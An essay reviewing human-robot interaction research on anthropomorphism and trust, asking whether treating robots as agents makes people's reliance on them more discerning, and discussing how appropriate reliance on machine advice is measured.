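People can treat a machine as an agent without believing that it has a mind. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system's behavior by attributing beliefs and desires to it and working out what it would be rational for it to do. Someone playing chess against a computer may move her queen because "the computer wants to take it". This is a good way to predict the computer's next move, and it doesn't commit her to thinking that the computer would enjoy the capture. Dennett contrasted the intentional stance with the "design stance", which means predicting a system's behavior from what its designers built it to do.

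Clark and Fischer think much everyday talk about machines wanting or seeing things is metaphorical. A pedestrian may ask whether a driverless car has "seen" her, but they think she would say no if asked whether it could literally see. This explanation is plausible for cars, but less obviously right for a robot that talks and offers to shake hands.

Psychologists who study how people perceive minds distinguish agency (capacities such as self-control and memory) from experience (capacities such as feeling pain and fear). According to Eng and colleagues, people see animals as low in agency but high in experience, and social robots as moderate in agency and low to moderate in experience. People can therefore sympathize with a robot without relying on it, and their sympathy does not justify reliance. In a 2013 experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues, people who watched a man punch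 and choke a toy dinosaur robot felt more pity for it than people who watched him stroke it.

Moral standing, meaning that a being's interests count morally for its own sake, is a separate question. In a study published in 2012, Peter Kahn and colleagues had 90 children and teenagers spend 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie. Afterwards, 60 per cent said that Robovie had feelings and 89 per cent said that a person could sell it, so at least 49 per cent said both. Clark and Fischer suggest that "Robovie" meant the character in the question about feelings and the artefact in the question about selling. But the answers may not conflict, because people also sell dogs, which have feelings. When asked whether Robovie was a living being, 38 per cent would not commit either way.

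Treating a robot as an embodied agent, in the sense used here, does not settle whether it is morally responsible or whether people can trust it rather than merely rely on it. A warehouse worker can expect a robot to head for the loading bay, and step out of its way, without thinking that it can suffer or deserve blame. Donati (2024), in *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative*, reports that the prevailing view among philosophers still reserves full trust for moral agents. She resists reducing people's dealings with autonomous machines to mere reliance, since those machines can do serious harm.

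### What physical presence does

In *Comparing a Computer Agent with a Humanoid Robot* (2007), Powers, Kiesler and colleagues tested how much difference a robot's physical presence makes. They asked 113 people to discuss their health habits with a machine for 10 to 15 minutes. Of these, 37 talked to a nursing robot called Pearl in the same room, 38 talked to Pearl live on a large screen, and 38 talked to an animated version of Pearl on either a monitor or the large screen.

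People rated the robot in the room as more trustworthy and more competent than the others. Trustworthiness ratings averaged 4.3 for the robot in the room and 3.6 for the animation on a monitor, and competence ratings averaged 5.3 and 4.7. Participants had some evidence to go on because they had just talked to the machine, but the conversation covered the same topics in every condition, so the robot in the room had not given better evidence of competence. Its presence seems to have raised trust without giving people more reason to trust it.

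The higher ratings did not clearly lead people to follow the robot's advice. The robot in the room had no statistically significant overall effect on whether people said they would exercise, floss or eat salad in the following week, and it made no difference to the calories in the snack bars they ate afterwards. People also disclosed less about their own bad behaviour to either version of the real robot, using about 16 words, compared with 29 to the animation on a monitor. Powers and colleagues attribute this to worry about being judged.

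Participants also remembered less of what the robot in the room had told them. When asked which activities it had said people do to keep their minds active, they recalled 1.4 on average, compared with 2.0 for the robot on the screen and 2.5 for the animations. Powers and colleagues suggest that the robot's presence may have distracted people, so they processed the information less deeply. If so, people may scrutinise a physical robot's advice less carefully even while paying more attention to the robot. But this result comes from a single question, and memory did not differ on multiple-choice questions.

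Wilma Bainbridge and colleagues found in 2011 that a robot's physical presence had a clearer effect on behaviour. They had people move books at the request of a humanoid robot that was either in the room or on a live video feed. People greeted the robot and cooperated with it in both conditions, but more of them followed its request to put books in a rubbish bin when it was in the room. They also gave the robot more personal space when it was physically present.

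The two experiments tested different kinds of influence. Pearl's advice was mostly about what people would do later at home, whereas the other robot's request called for an immediate response. A request may be harder to refuse when whoever makes it is physically present, even if you doubt that it makes sense. Bainbridge and colleagues interpreted compliance as a sign of trust, but people could also have complied out of politeness or because they assumed the experimenters had approved the request. Whatever the reason, throwing away books because a robot says to does not clearly show good judgment. If the request had been a malfunction, the robot's presence would have made people more likely to act on the error.

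Physical presence does not always increase influence. Powers and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Yamato and colleagues in which a small robotic rabbit and an animated rabbit on a screen recommended names for colours. People felt closer to the robotic rabbit, but the animated one influenced their choice of names more.

### Tools or teammates

Researchers disagree about whether designers should encourage people to treat machines as teammates. In 2004, the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues set out ten challenges for making automation a "team player". They argued that people and machines sharing a task must be able to predict and redirect each other, and must have common ground, meaning shared knowledge of what is going on. A machine that changes what it is doing without making this clear can leave its operators acting on mistaken beliefs about it.

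The GPS receiver on the *Royal Majesty*, with its easily missed warning, illustrates the problem. A human navigator who had started guessing the ship's position would have been expected to tell the officers and make sure they understood. Clark and Fischer describe a machine that handles a much smaller problem well. When a visitor told a robot concierge that she needed to powder her nose, it asked her to rephrase. She then asked for the bathroom, and it directed her to aisle 13.

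Some jobs also depend on a relationship with the user. *Anthropomorphism in Human–Robot Co-evolution* describes social robotics as an attempt to build machines that users can regard as conversation partners, for work such as coaching and companionship. Takayama cites a six-week study of Autom, a robotic weight-loss coach, in which people kept recording their food and exercise for twice as long with the robot as with a paper log or a computer running the same software. The result supports giving the coach a body, although longer record-keeping does not necessarily lead to weight loss.

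The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that designers should build powerful tools that people control rather than machines that imitate colleagues. In his view, calling a machine a teammate encourages people to expect human abilities that it lacks and obscures who is responsible for what it does. In a related argument in 2007, Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass doubted that robots could be real teammates, because members of a human team share goals and can put the group's needs before their own.

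The da Vinci surgical robot shows why responsibility matters in design. According to Takayama, its makers had to leave out autonomous behaviour for legal reasons and to get regulatory approval, so the robot's movements corresponded directly to the surgeon's. If the robot had chosen some movements itself, it would have been harder to say who had made a mistake.

Each side can accept some of what the other recommends. A GPS receiver can give a loud warning that it has lost its signal without having a name or a face, and a talking humanoid may give no such warning. There are strong reasons for almost any equipment that people supervise to report its condition and accept correction. The case for making machines resemble colleagues is weaker outside jobs where the relationship is part of the service, because the resemblance may increase trust without improving performance, as Pearl's presence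 seems to have done.

The same robot can be both a tool and a teammate. According to a US National Science Foundation award summary reproduced by Grantome, most collaborative robots in long-term use at homes, workplaces and schools readily switch between the two roles. The summary describes planned research with children and gives no figures for this claim, but the claim fits Takayama's observations of Roomba owners. Some insist that their Roomba is just a machine but still cheer it on when it gets stuck.

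The researchers planned to study what happens to trust when a robot changes roles. A change in role could affect how closely people monitor the robot. For example, a nurse might question a hospital robot that tells her which medicine to give, but not think to read the label when the same robot silently delivers a box.

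## Does treating a robot as an agent make reliance more discerning?

If a nurse reads the label on a box because the robot that brought it seems like a colleague who could make a mistake, treating the robot as an agent has made her more careful. But her reliance has become more discerning only if she checks more when the robot is more likely to be wrong. If she reads every label twice or refuses every box, she is more cautious but no better at telling good deliveries from bad.

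### The argument and where it comes from

Nobody seems to have published a full argument that treating a robot as an agent makes reliance more discerning. The closest is a suggestion by Maehigashi, Tsumura and Yamada (2022), in *Experimental Investigation of Trust in Anthropomorphic Agents as Task Partners*. They note that people tend to overtrust an AI until it errs and distrust it afterwards, and that both tendencies are weaker when the partner is human. Since people behave socially towards humanlike robots, Maehigashi and colleagues suggest that these tendencies "might be suppressed toward a social robot" as well.

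That claim is about how much people trust a robot overall. The stronger claim, that they follow it at the right moments, has to be reconstructed. People vet what other agents tell them by considering the agents' motives and principles as well as their skill. They also expect agents to make mistakes, so they monitor even a good one and don't abandon it after a single error. If people treat a robot as an agent, these habits should carry over, and they should follow the robot when it is likely to be right and hold back when it is not.

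The argument could fail even if all of this is true of how people treat each other. The habits might not carry over to robots, or they might carry over but not help people detect the mistakes that robots make.

Maehigashi and colleagues' experiment gives their suggestion limited support. They recruited 258 people online and analysed the answers of 156. Each person did 36 sums, or judged the emotion in 36 photographs of faces, after seeing a partner's answer to each one. The researchers presented the partner as an AI, a human or a social robot. It got the first 12 problems right, the next 12 wrong and the last 12 right, and participants regularly rated how much they trusted it.

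People trusted the AI more than the human before they started the sums, and their trust in the AI fell further when the errors began. Average trust in the robot, which participants saw only in a picture, was between the two. But it did not differ significantly from trust in either, so we can't conclude that a humanlike body made trust rise and fall less.

Participants' accuracy is more informative than their ratings. If people with the robot had been better at rejecting its 12 wrong answers while still accepting its right ones, they should have solved more problems, but the type of partner made no significant difference to accuracy. The emotion task is a fairer test, because having a partner helped there, while the sums were easy enough to do alone. People did no better with the robot on that task either.

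### Vigilance about motives

In 2010 the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and colleagues introduced the term "epistemic vigilance" for the mental abilities people use to avoid being misinformed by others. People assess both the source, such as whether a speaker is competent and honest, and the content, such as whether a claim fits with what they already know. Sperber and colleagues compared this vigilance to walking along a busy street, where pedestrians trust each other not to collide but look out for anyone who isn't watching where he is going.

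That comparison is attractive because the pedestrians keep monitoring the strangers they trust, whereas the officers of the *Royal Majesty* trusted their GPS and stopped checking. Presumptive trust would do much less damage if people were as vigilant towards machines as they are towards strangers on a pavement.

Lebrun, Vonasch and Bartneck (2024), in *Too good to be true*, tested whether people suspect a robot's motives. A young man or a small humanoid robot called Nao offered passers-by a cookie, claiming to have some left over from a meal with friends, and offered some of them two dollars to eat one. An unexplained payment can make people imagine a hidden catch, which the researchers call a "phantom cost", even though money ought to make the offer more attractive.

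At a university in New Zealand, 224 people received the offer in person. When the robot offered only a cookie, 61 per cent accepted, compared with 30 per cent when it added the money. Acceptance of the man's offers fell similarly, from 65 to 24 per cent. When asked to explain their choice, 7 of the 56 people the robot had offered only a cookie mentioned a suspicion, such as poison, compared with 28 of the 60 it had also offered money.

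Another 466 people, all Americans, saw a picture of the man or the robot online and imagined receiving the offer. The money again reduced acceptance, from 53 to 40 per cent for the robot and from 26 to 12 per cent for the man. They also rated, from 1 to 7, whether the offer had hidden reasons behind it. With the money included, the man's offer scored 5.1 and the robot's 4.0, so participants suspected the robot less than the man, who made the same offer.

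The experiment is good evidence that people can be wary of a robot's offer for reasons unrelated to whether the robot works. The cookies were harmless, so the people who refused gave up a free snack and two dollars. Refusing was still sensible given what they knew, since strangers seldom pay people to eat. Testing whether their suspicion was discerning would require some offers with a real catch and some without.

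Lebrun and colleagues also had no ordinary machine for comparison. If a vending machine paid people to take its cookies, they might be just as suspicious of whoever had filled it. Some of the people who turned the robot down may likewise have been suspicious of its owner. Also, 388 people noticed the robot and walked on, compared with 17 who ignored the man, so those who stopped for the robot may have been unusually curious about it.

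An interviewee in *Adaptable robots, ethics, and trust* worried about cloakroom attendants stealing from his coat, but said he would trust a robotic cloakroom because robots only do what someone has told them to do. He dropped a check because he saw no agent, but this gives the argument little support, since he was right that the robot would have no use for his wallet. He also still considered the person who might actually rob him, adding that a designer could have built in something malicious.

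Being suspicious of motives protects people only when the danger comes from motives. The software that misread an invoice and the GPS receiver with a loose cable had no motives. Ullrich and colleagues point out that a person who knows they are trusted will feel they must not let the other person down, whereas an artefact has no such feeling.

Vigilance about content does work on machines. A clerk who opens an invoice because the amount looks odd is comparing the software's output with what she already knows. She can do that without thinking of the software as an agent.

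### Ability, benevolence and integrity

In Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's 1995 model of trust, people judge whether someone deserves trust on three grounds: ability (whether the person can do the job), benevolence (whether they care about the interests of the person trusting them) and integrity (whether they keep to acceptable principles). A customer who suspects a shop's robot of favouring the more expensive product doubts its benevolence, but she can still believe its directions to the toilets.

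People distinguish these grounds when they judge robots, but do not weigh them as they would for a human. *Automation Biases in Human-Robot Trust Interactions* (Alarcon, 2021) summarises studies for the US Air Force in which a human or robot partner let people down in ability, benevolence or integrity. Robots lost more perceived trustworthiness than humans did, especially after failures of ability. People therefore seem to have held the robot to the standard they apply to equipment, even though it was their partner. The argument for treating robots as agents depends on people judging them by the standard they apply to agents instead.

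People can also ask about all three grounds without treating the machine as an agent. Lee and See derived their grounds for trusting automation (performance, purpose and process) from Mayer and colleagues' list. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* applies them to a factory robot that is supposed to avoid hitting people. A worker can ask whether the robot's developers and her employer intended it to avoid collisions, whether its algorithms consistently carry out that intention, and whether it actually avoids people. She can find answers in the maintenance contract, the test reports and her own experience on the factory floor, but almost none in the robot's manner.

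Treating the robot as an agent could make the worker's judgement worse in this respect. If a colleague remembers her name and asks about her weekend, that is weak evidence that he cares about her, but the same behaviour from a robot is evidence that its developers wrote a friendly script. If she counts the script as benevolence, she will be judging the robot partly on something that gives her no information about it.

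### Forgiveness after errors

In three experiments published in 2016, Ewart de Visser and colleagues gave people advice that gradually became less reliable. The advice came from a computer, a humanlike character on a screen (an avatar) or a human. Trust in the more humanlike advisers held up better, an effect the researchers called "trust resilience", and the difference was larger under greater uncertainty. When the advisers tried to repair trust as a person might, the differences between them largely disappeared.

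These results fit the idea that people expect mistakes from an agent but not from a machine. They are also relevant to a disagreement Alarcon describes between Nass and Moon's view of computers and the view that people judge machines by separate standards. De Visser and colleagues proposed that both views can be right, depending on how humanlike the machine is.

However, trust can be resilient without being discerning. Suppose an adviser that was always right starts being right only half the time, and people now expect the computer to be right 30 per cent of the time and the avatar 60 per cent. The avatar's users are closer to the truth, and their forgiveness has kept them from abandoning advice that is still of some use. Now suppose the adviser gets worse until it is right only one time in ten, and expectations drop to 10 per cent for the computer and 45 per cent for the avatar. The same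 forgiveness leaves the avatar's users following an adviser that is nearly always wrong.

The advice in these experiments kept getting worse, so the people whose trust fell least were in one sense responding least to the evidence. In Lee and See's terms, their trust had lower resolution. This is all the more worrying because a humanlike appearance did most to sustain trust when people couldn't easily tell whether the advice was right, which is when they most need to notice that an adviser is failing.

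In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration*, Guo (2026) examined forgiveness with a physically present robot. Participants built block structures with guidance from either a human or a humanlike robot called Navel. The teammate made a mistake, then apologised, explained what had happened and promised to do better. Trust started lower for the robot than for the human and fell less after the mistake. By the end, only trust in the robot had returned to its original level.

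Boyle and Bonacich's rule would produce this pattern even if people forgave the robot no more readily than the human. Suppose trust in the human starts at 80 and trust in the robot at 50, and each experience moves trust a tenth of the way towards 0 for a failure or 100 for a success. One failure lowers trust in the human to 72 and trust in the robot to 45. One success then raises trust in the human to 74.8, still well below 80, and trust in the robot to 50.5. Trust in the human falls more and recovers less only because it started higher.

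Guo used questionnaires, so the thesis does not show whether participants became better at spotting bad instructions. Participants came to see the robot as more benevolent over time, but at the end they were still less willing to rely on it than on the human.

Guo's result contradicts Alarcon's, in which robots lost more trust than humans did. Differences in the tasks or the failures could explain the disagreement. Neither study tests the argument directly, because robots differ from humans in many ways besides how far people treat them as agents. A better comparison would use the same robot twice, once introduced as a colleague and once as equipment.

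Humanlike behaviour can also make people less forgiving. IMPO's *When Expressive Humanoid Robots Are Awkward, People Become Wary, Study Says* describes an experiment in which a humanoid robot made conversational mistakes. When the robot was expressive, its mistakes caused more suspicion and a greater loss of trust than when it showed no emotion, and it influenced participants' decisions less. Brain scans showed activity in regions that the researchers associate with monitoring uncertainty and inferring intentions. The researchers interpret the results to mean that people took the expressive robot's mistakes as breaches of social norms and the emotionless robot's as technical faults.

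Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing vigilance towards a robot as an agent, although all the participants were young men and met only one design of robot. But an awkward reply is poor evidence that a robot's advice is bad, just as a doctor who is bad at small talk may still be excellent at diagnosis. If the expressive and emotionless robots gave equally good advice, participants who discounted the expressive robot's advice were being less discerning.

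### Following a robot through smoke

The best-known evidence that people over-rely on robots comes from a simulated fire. Paul Robinette and colleagues published the experiment in 2016, and two of the researchers recount it in a Communications of the ACM column by Alan Wagner, Jason Borenstein and Ayanna Howard. A robot guided each participant to a meeting room, in some cases making obvious mistakes on the way. While the participant filled in a survey behind a closed door, the researchers filled the corridor with smoke, which set off the fire alarms. When the participant came out, the robot was pointing away from the route they had arrived by, in a direction that contradicted an emergency exit sign.

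In the main experiment, all 26 participants followed the robot, although half of them had just seen it navigate badly. Robinette and colleagues then tested small groups with more blatant failures. In one version, an experimenter told participants on the way to the meeting room that the robot had broken down again, and some still followed it in the emergency. Across all the versions, 95 per cent of participants followed the robot or stayed beside it.

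These results are better evidence about discernment than trust ratings are. A robot that gets lost on the way to a meeting room is a worse guide to an exit, so participants who had seen it get lost should have followed it less often, but in the main experiment they did not. Time pressure may have contributed, and some people may have assumed that a university would not put them in real danger. But participants did not have to depend on the robot, because an exit sign and a familiar way out were both available.

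It is less clear that treating the robot as an agent caused the problem. Most participants said afterwards that they had followed it because they felt it knew more than they did, or because they believed it would not or could not be programmed to mislead people. The first reason treats the robot as an agent, but the second is presumptive trust in a machine and its makers. A defender of the argument could therefore say that these people would have been safer if they had seen the robot as a fallible colleague.

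Robinette and colleagues' experiment can't show which of these readings is right, because it didn't compare the robot with something nobody would take for an agent, such as a lit arrow on a wheeled stand. If people had also followed the arrow, the robot's apparent agency would explain little of why they followed the robot.

### Letting a robot into the building

People sometimes suspect a robot and help it anyway. Serena Booth, then an undergraduate at Harvard, remotely controlled a knee-high wheeled robot that asked students to let it into dormitories with keycard locks. *In automation we trust* (Zewe, 2016) describes her 72 trials, which involved 108 people. Students who were alone let the robot in 19 per cent of the time, while groups did so 71 per cent of the time. When Booth disguised it as a delivery robot carrying cookies for an invented company, people on their own let it in 76 per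 cent of the time.

Students on their own were therefore wary of a robot with no apparent reason to be there. Their refusal rate is some evidence that they vetted it, and is hard to reconcile with blind trust. The cookies made the difference, but they were a weak credential, because anyone could have put cookies on a robot. A human courier with a pizza box might have got in just as easily, though, so the students may have applied the same lax standard to the robot that they apply to people. If so, they treated it as an agent without becoming more discerning.

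The vetting was also superficial. Only one of the 108 people asked whether the robot had card access. Students who said in follow-up interviews that they had felt threatened by the robot were just as likely to have helped it as those who had not. According to Wagner, Borenstein and Howard, 15 participants thought the robot might be a bomb, and 13 of them let it in. Some may have thought of a bomb only when interviewed. If they did think of it when they met the robot, their vigilance had almost no effect on whether they let it in.

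One student told Booth that she had let the robot in so she could film it for Snapchat. She may not have trusted it at all.

### Advice about whether to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested whether a robot's body and humanlike manner change how far people rely on it. Participants played drone operators. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight images of destinations for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried and how confident they were, and a robot agreed or disagreed. Participants could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

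The robot's opinions were random, but participants did not know this and never learned whether their answers were right. The robot did tell them that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. To make people take the task seriously, the researchers reminded them that errors could mean the suffering and death of children.

In the first experiment, 135 people worked either with a life-sized humanoid robot in the room or with an animated version projected at the same size. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58.3 per cent of the time. Their first answers were right in 72.1 per cent of rounds, but accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent when the robot disagreed. Holbrook and colleagues had predicted that the robot in the room would have more influence, but they found no effect of its physical presence on reversals, decisions to fire or confidence.

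They suspected that both versions were so humanlike that a body could add little. So in the second experiment, 423 people did the task online with one of three virtual robots. The first was the same talking, gesturing humanoid. The second was an inert machine with a camera, which responded to participants in the same words. The third was the same machine, but during the task it only displayed its opinion as text. When the robot disagreed, people reversed their answer 67.9 per cent of the time with the humanoid, 68.9 per cent with the talking machine and 65.1 per cent with the machine that used text.

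A robot's responsiveness in conversation therefore had a slight effect, and looking human did not add to it. Participants who dealt with the more agent-like robots were slightly more likely to reverse their first answers on the robot's advice. They could expect to do worse by switching, because the advice was random and their first answers were right 65 per cent of the time.

Participants showed some discernment. In both experiments they were more likely to reverse a wrong answer than a right one. They also tended to stand by answers they felt sure of. In the first experiment, people who resisted the robot had rated their initial confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who gave in. These results show that participants had some idea of how well they remembered the image, but not that they had any insight into the robot. The main analyses do not test whether a body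 or a humanlike manner made people more or less discerning.

Participants also could not have discovered that the robot was useless, since nobody told them the answers. They presumed that it was good at the task. In the second experiment, they rated its ability at 3.8 out of 5 on average and their own at 2.9. Anyone who believed the robot was better at the task had good reason to defer to it. The robot's admission that it was fallible had not made participants wary of it, although, according to the argument, people are wary of fallible agents.

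This experiment was a game in which participants had nothing personally at stake, and a real operator would have training and other sources of information. Still, of the experiments described here, it most directly compares robots that seem more and less like agents, and it provides no sign that agent-like robots make people more discerning.

### Which experiments measured discernment

Humanlike design has clearer benefits for how people feel about robots than for how well they work with them. A 2021 meta-analysis by Eileen Roesler, Dietrich Manzey and Linda Onnasch combined 78 studies with about 6,000 participants. Overall, humanlike features had a medium-sized positive effect on the measured outcomes, most of which concerned how people perceived the robot. They did not improve task performance. If they made people much more discerning, performance should have improved wherever success depended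 on knowing when to follow the robot. But many of the tasks in these studies do not depend on that, so the meta-analysis is only weak evidence against the argument.

To measure discernment, an experiment has to include cases where people should follow the machine and cases where they should not, and record what people do in each. To test the argument, it also has to vary how much the machine seems like an agent. Most of the experiments lack at least one of these features.

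| Study | Comparison between agents | Was the machine sometimes right and sometimes wrong? | What the researchers recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maehigashi and colleagues | Pictures of an AI, a robot and a human | Yes | Trust ratings and overall accuracy |
| Lebrun and colleagues | Robot and human, in person and on screen | No | Whether people accepted an offer, and why |
| Robinette and colleagues | None | It guided some people badly before the emergency | Whether people followed it |
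| Booth | None | No | Whether people let it in |
| Holbrook and colleagues | Physical and projected robots; more and less humanlike robots | Yes, at random | Whether people changed their answers |
| Guo | Robot and human | It made one mistake | Trust questionnaires |

Only Holbrook and colleagues' experiments have every feature, but the robot's opinions in them were worthless, so the best policy was to ignore them all. The experiments therefore couldn't test whether people could tell when to rely on the robot. If the robot had been right 90 per cent of the time on clear images and 50 per cent on blurred ones, the researchers could have seen whether people with the humanoid were better at following it on the clear images and ignoring it on the blurred ones. De Visser and colleagues did vary the quality of advice over time, but their main conclusion is about how well trust survived the change.

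Robinette and colleagues' experiment measured whether people use a robot's past failures to decide whether to follow it, which is close to measuring discernment. It shows that people can be undiscerning about a robot. But because it did not compare the robot with a less agent-like machine, it doesn't show whether people would have been more or less discerning with another kind of device.

The trust ratings are also open to question. *Trust(worthiness) Issues with Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, published in 2026 by Onnasch, Roesler, Lionel Robert and de Visser, criticizes how researchers measure trust in robots. Some of them also worked on the meta-analysis and the resilience experiments, so they have used these methods themselves. The pun in the title refers to a common confusion between trustworthiness and trust. A questionnaire that asks whether a robot seems competent or sincere measures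 how trustworthy people find it, not whether they would let it decide something that matters to them. Guo found that the two kinds of answer diverged.

This distinction is especially important for humanlike robots. A face and a friendly voice can easily raise a robot's score for sincerity, because a friendly manner normally suggests sincerity. Researchers who report this score as trust may conclude that humanlike design changes reliance when it has only changed people's impressions. They could also miss a real effect on reliance, because a humanlike robot could score no better on a questionnaire and still be harder to refuse in person.

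### Advice to designers

Wagner, Borenstein and Howard advise designers to consider, at least in some cases, leaving out features that encourage people to anthropomorphise a robot. They worry that people underestimate how likely a robot is to fail, or how bad a failure would be. In their view, humanlike features create a false sense of familiarity, so people expect humanlike responses from a robot that may be much more dangerous than a person in its place. *Overtrusting robots* likewise holds that humanlike robots invite a different kind of trust than a robot arm in a car factory does.

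The evidence does not justify making a robot seem more like a colleague to keep people vigilant, although the argument for treating robots as agents would support doing so. Lebrun and colleagues' participants became suspicious of a robot only because it behaved strangely. Designers could not reasonably use the same method to keep nurses alert around a medicine robot, because the robot would have to make suspicious offers.

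The case for removing humanlike features is also weaker than the column implies. The column's warning rests mainly on the emergency and dormitory experiments, neither of which compared more and less humanlike robots. Wagner later worked with Holbrook on the drone experiments, which included that comparison. In those experiments, replacing the talking humanoid with a machine that displayed text would have reduced reversals from about 68 to 65 in every 100 disagreements.

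## Discerning reliance: how to measure and encourage it

Reliance is discerning when a person follows a machine's right advice more often than its wrong advice, so researchers need both rates to measure it. Relying on a machine less isn't always an improvement, because people may be rejecting more wrong advice, more right advice, or both.

### Three users of one machine

Suppose a machine answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 of them right. With only two possible answers, a user who rejects wrong advice always ends up with the right answer. Three users follow the machine to different degrees:

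| User | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Difference | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76 of 80 (95%) | 19 of 20 (95%) | 0 points | 76 + 1 = 77 |
| B | 72 of 80 (90%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 50 points | 72 + 12 = 84 |
| C | 48 of 80 (60%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 50 points | 48 + 18 = 66 |

Someone who followed the machine blindly would get 80 right. A does slightly worse because four of the five pieces of advice she rejects were right. B rejects 20, of which 12 were wrong, and finishes four answers ahead of the machine. C catches 18 of the machine's 20 errors, more than anyone else, but finishes last because he also rejects 32 right answers.

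B and C are equally good at telling right advice from wrong, as measured by the difference between their two rates. They also score equally under signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate a person's ability to detect something from their readiness to report it. But C relies on the machine less overall, so with a machine that is usually right, he gets 18 fewer answers right than B.

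The same caution would help C with a worse machine. If the machine got only 40 questions right and the users kept their rates, B would get 36 + 36 = 72 correct answers and C would get 24 + 54 = 78.

C may also be right to be cautious if following wrong advice does much more harm than rejecting right advice. If it does five times as much, B's mistakes with the original machine add up to 8 + (5 × 8) = 48 units of harm and C's to 32 + (5 × 2) = 42. C does less harm than B whenever the ratio is above four. A user therefore needs both the ability to tell good advice from bad and a general level of reliance that suits the machine and the stakes.

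### Agreement without reliance

The two rates can be misleading if researchers record only final answers. Suppose a user, D, never looks at the advice and gets 80 per cent of the questions right by himself, with errors independent of the machine's. His answers will match about 64 of the 80 right pieces of advice (80 per cent) and 4 of the 20 wrong ones (20 per cent). The 60-point difference makes D look more discerning than B, although he did not rely on the machine.

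Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, avoid this problem by asking people for an answer before showing them the advice. They then count only cases where either the person's first answer or the machine's advice was right, but not both. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the machine's answer when it was right and their own was wrong. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their own answer when it was right and the machine's was wrong. D never changes his mind, so he would correctly score zero on relative AI reliance and 100 per cent on relative self-reliance.

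Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and machine together do better than either would alone. B meets this standard if she would get fewer than 84 answers right by herself. C cannot meet it, because the machine alone gets 80 right, but his reliance is still discerning. Nobody can meet the standard if the machine's errors have no pattern a person could recognise. In that case, someone who wants as many right answers as possible should always follow a machine that is better than they are and never follow one that is worse.

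In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers chose the reviews so that half of the AI's advice was wrong. Some participants saw only the AI's verdict, while others also saw highlighting on the words that influenced it. Those without highlighting kept their right answers 71.9 per cent of the time when the AI was wrong, which the researchers take as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice fairly well.

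But 71.9 per cent also means that they switched to wrong advice 28.1 per cent of the time, almost as often as they switched to right advice (29.6 per cent). They seem to have been reluctant to change their minds rather than good at spotting errors. With highlighting, people switched to right advice 38.9 per cent of the time and to wrong advice 30.6 per cent of the time, so they were somewhat more discerning. The increase in switching to right advice was only just statistically significant, and even with highlighting, people did not do significantly better with the AI than alone.

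Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that asking people to answer before they see the advice may also make them stick to their answer, and that many people at work see the advice straight away. They therefore study how much people rely on advice they see from the start, and how well they choose when to follow it.

Their formulas show why C could not have beaten the machine. He follows only 50 of its 100 answers, so he must reject at least 30 of the 80 right ones and can get at most 70 answers right. If a machine is right 80 per cent of the time, anyone who follows less than 60 per cent of its advice will do worse than the machine.

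Schoeffer and colleagues also score how well people choose, from 0 for the worst possible choices at their overall level of reliance to 1 for the best. B scores 0.6 and C scores 0.9, since C could hardly have chosen his 50 answers better. Someone who chose at random would score 0.2 at B's level of reliance and 0.5 at C's. B and C are therefore both 0.4 above chance, which agrees with the simple difference. A researcher who reported only the raw scores could wrongly conclude that C was more discerning than B.

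*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly distinguishes losses caused by following advice too often or too rarely from losses caused by failing to tell cases apart. The two kinds of loss need different remedies. C might improve if somebody told him how accurate the machine is, whereas A needs help to recognise the machine's mistakes.

Many experiments cannot make that distinction. Of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 measured the accuracy of final decisions, which cannot by itself show why people did well or badly. Ten used the rates that Schemmer and colleagues proposed. Twenty recruited novices, often for tasks outside their knowledge, so the results may not apply to radiologists or ships' officers.

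### Training and forced decisions

A remedy for over-reliance can make people more discerning, or it can make them reject so much good advice that they lose more than they gain by catching errors. If an experiment measures only how often people follow wrong advice, both outcomes can look like success.

One remedy is to let people see a machine fail during training. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in a 2008 experiment with an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated life-support system. They told some participants that the aid could be wrong and let others experience wrong diagnoses in training. Those who had experienced failures later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, although many checks were still incomplete. Evidence about this particular aid had replaced some of their presumptive trust.

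More checking gives people a better chance of telling right diagnoses from wrong ones, but they still have to interpret what they find. Training with failures can also mislead people about how common failures are. If a machine fails once in 200 cases and a trainer shows three failures in an hour, trainees may think it fails much more often than it does. They could then reject a good machine, like the people who abandoned good forecasting models after seeing them err. A trainer can reduce this risk by stating the real error rate and explaining what usually causes failures. Trainees who have seen only one kind of failure may also miss other kinds.

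Another approach is to make people think at the moment of decision. Designers call these measures cognitive forcing functions, a term from medicine and other fields where a checklist or compulsory pause can interrupt a hasty judgement. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75 per cent of the time.

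Buçinca and colleagues compared two designs that showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately with three that did not. In one of the three, participants had to decide before they saw the suggestion and could then change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64 per cent of the time with the immediate suggestions and 48 per cent of the time with the forcing functions. The share who found the right ingredient rose from 8 to 27 per cent with the forcing functions. But participants who worked without any AI found it 49 per cent of the time on the same questions, so the forcing functions restored less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's wrong suggestions.

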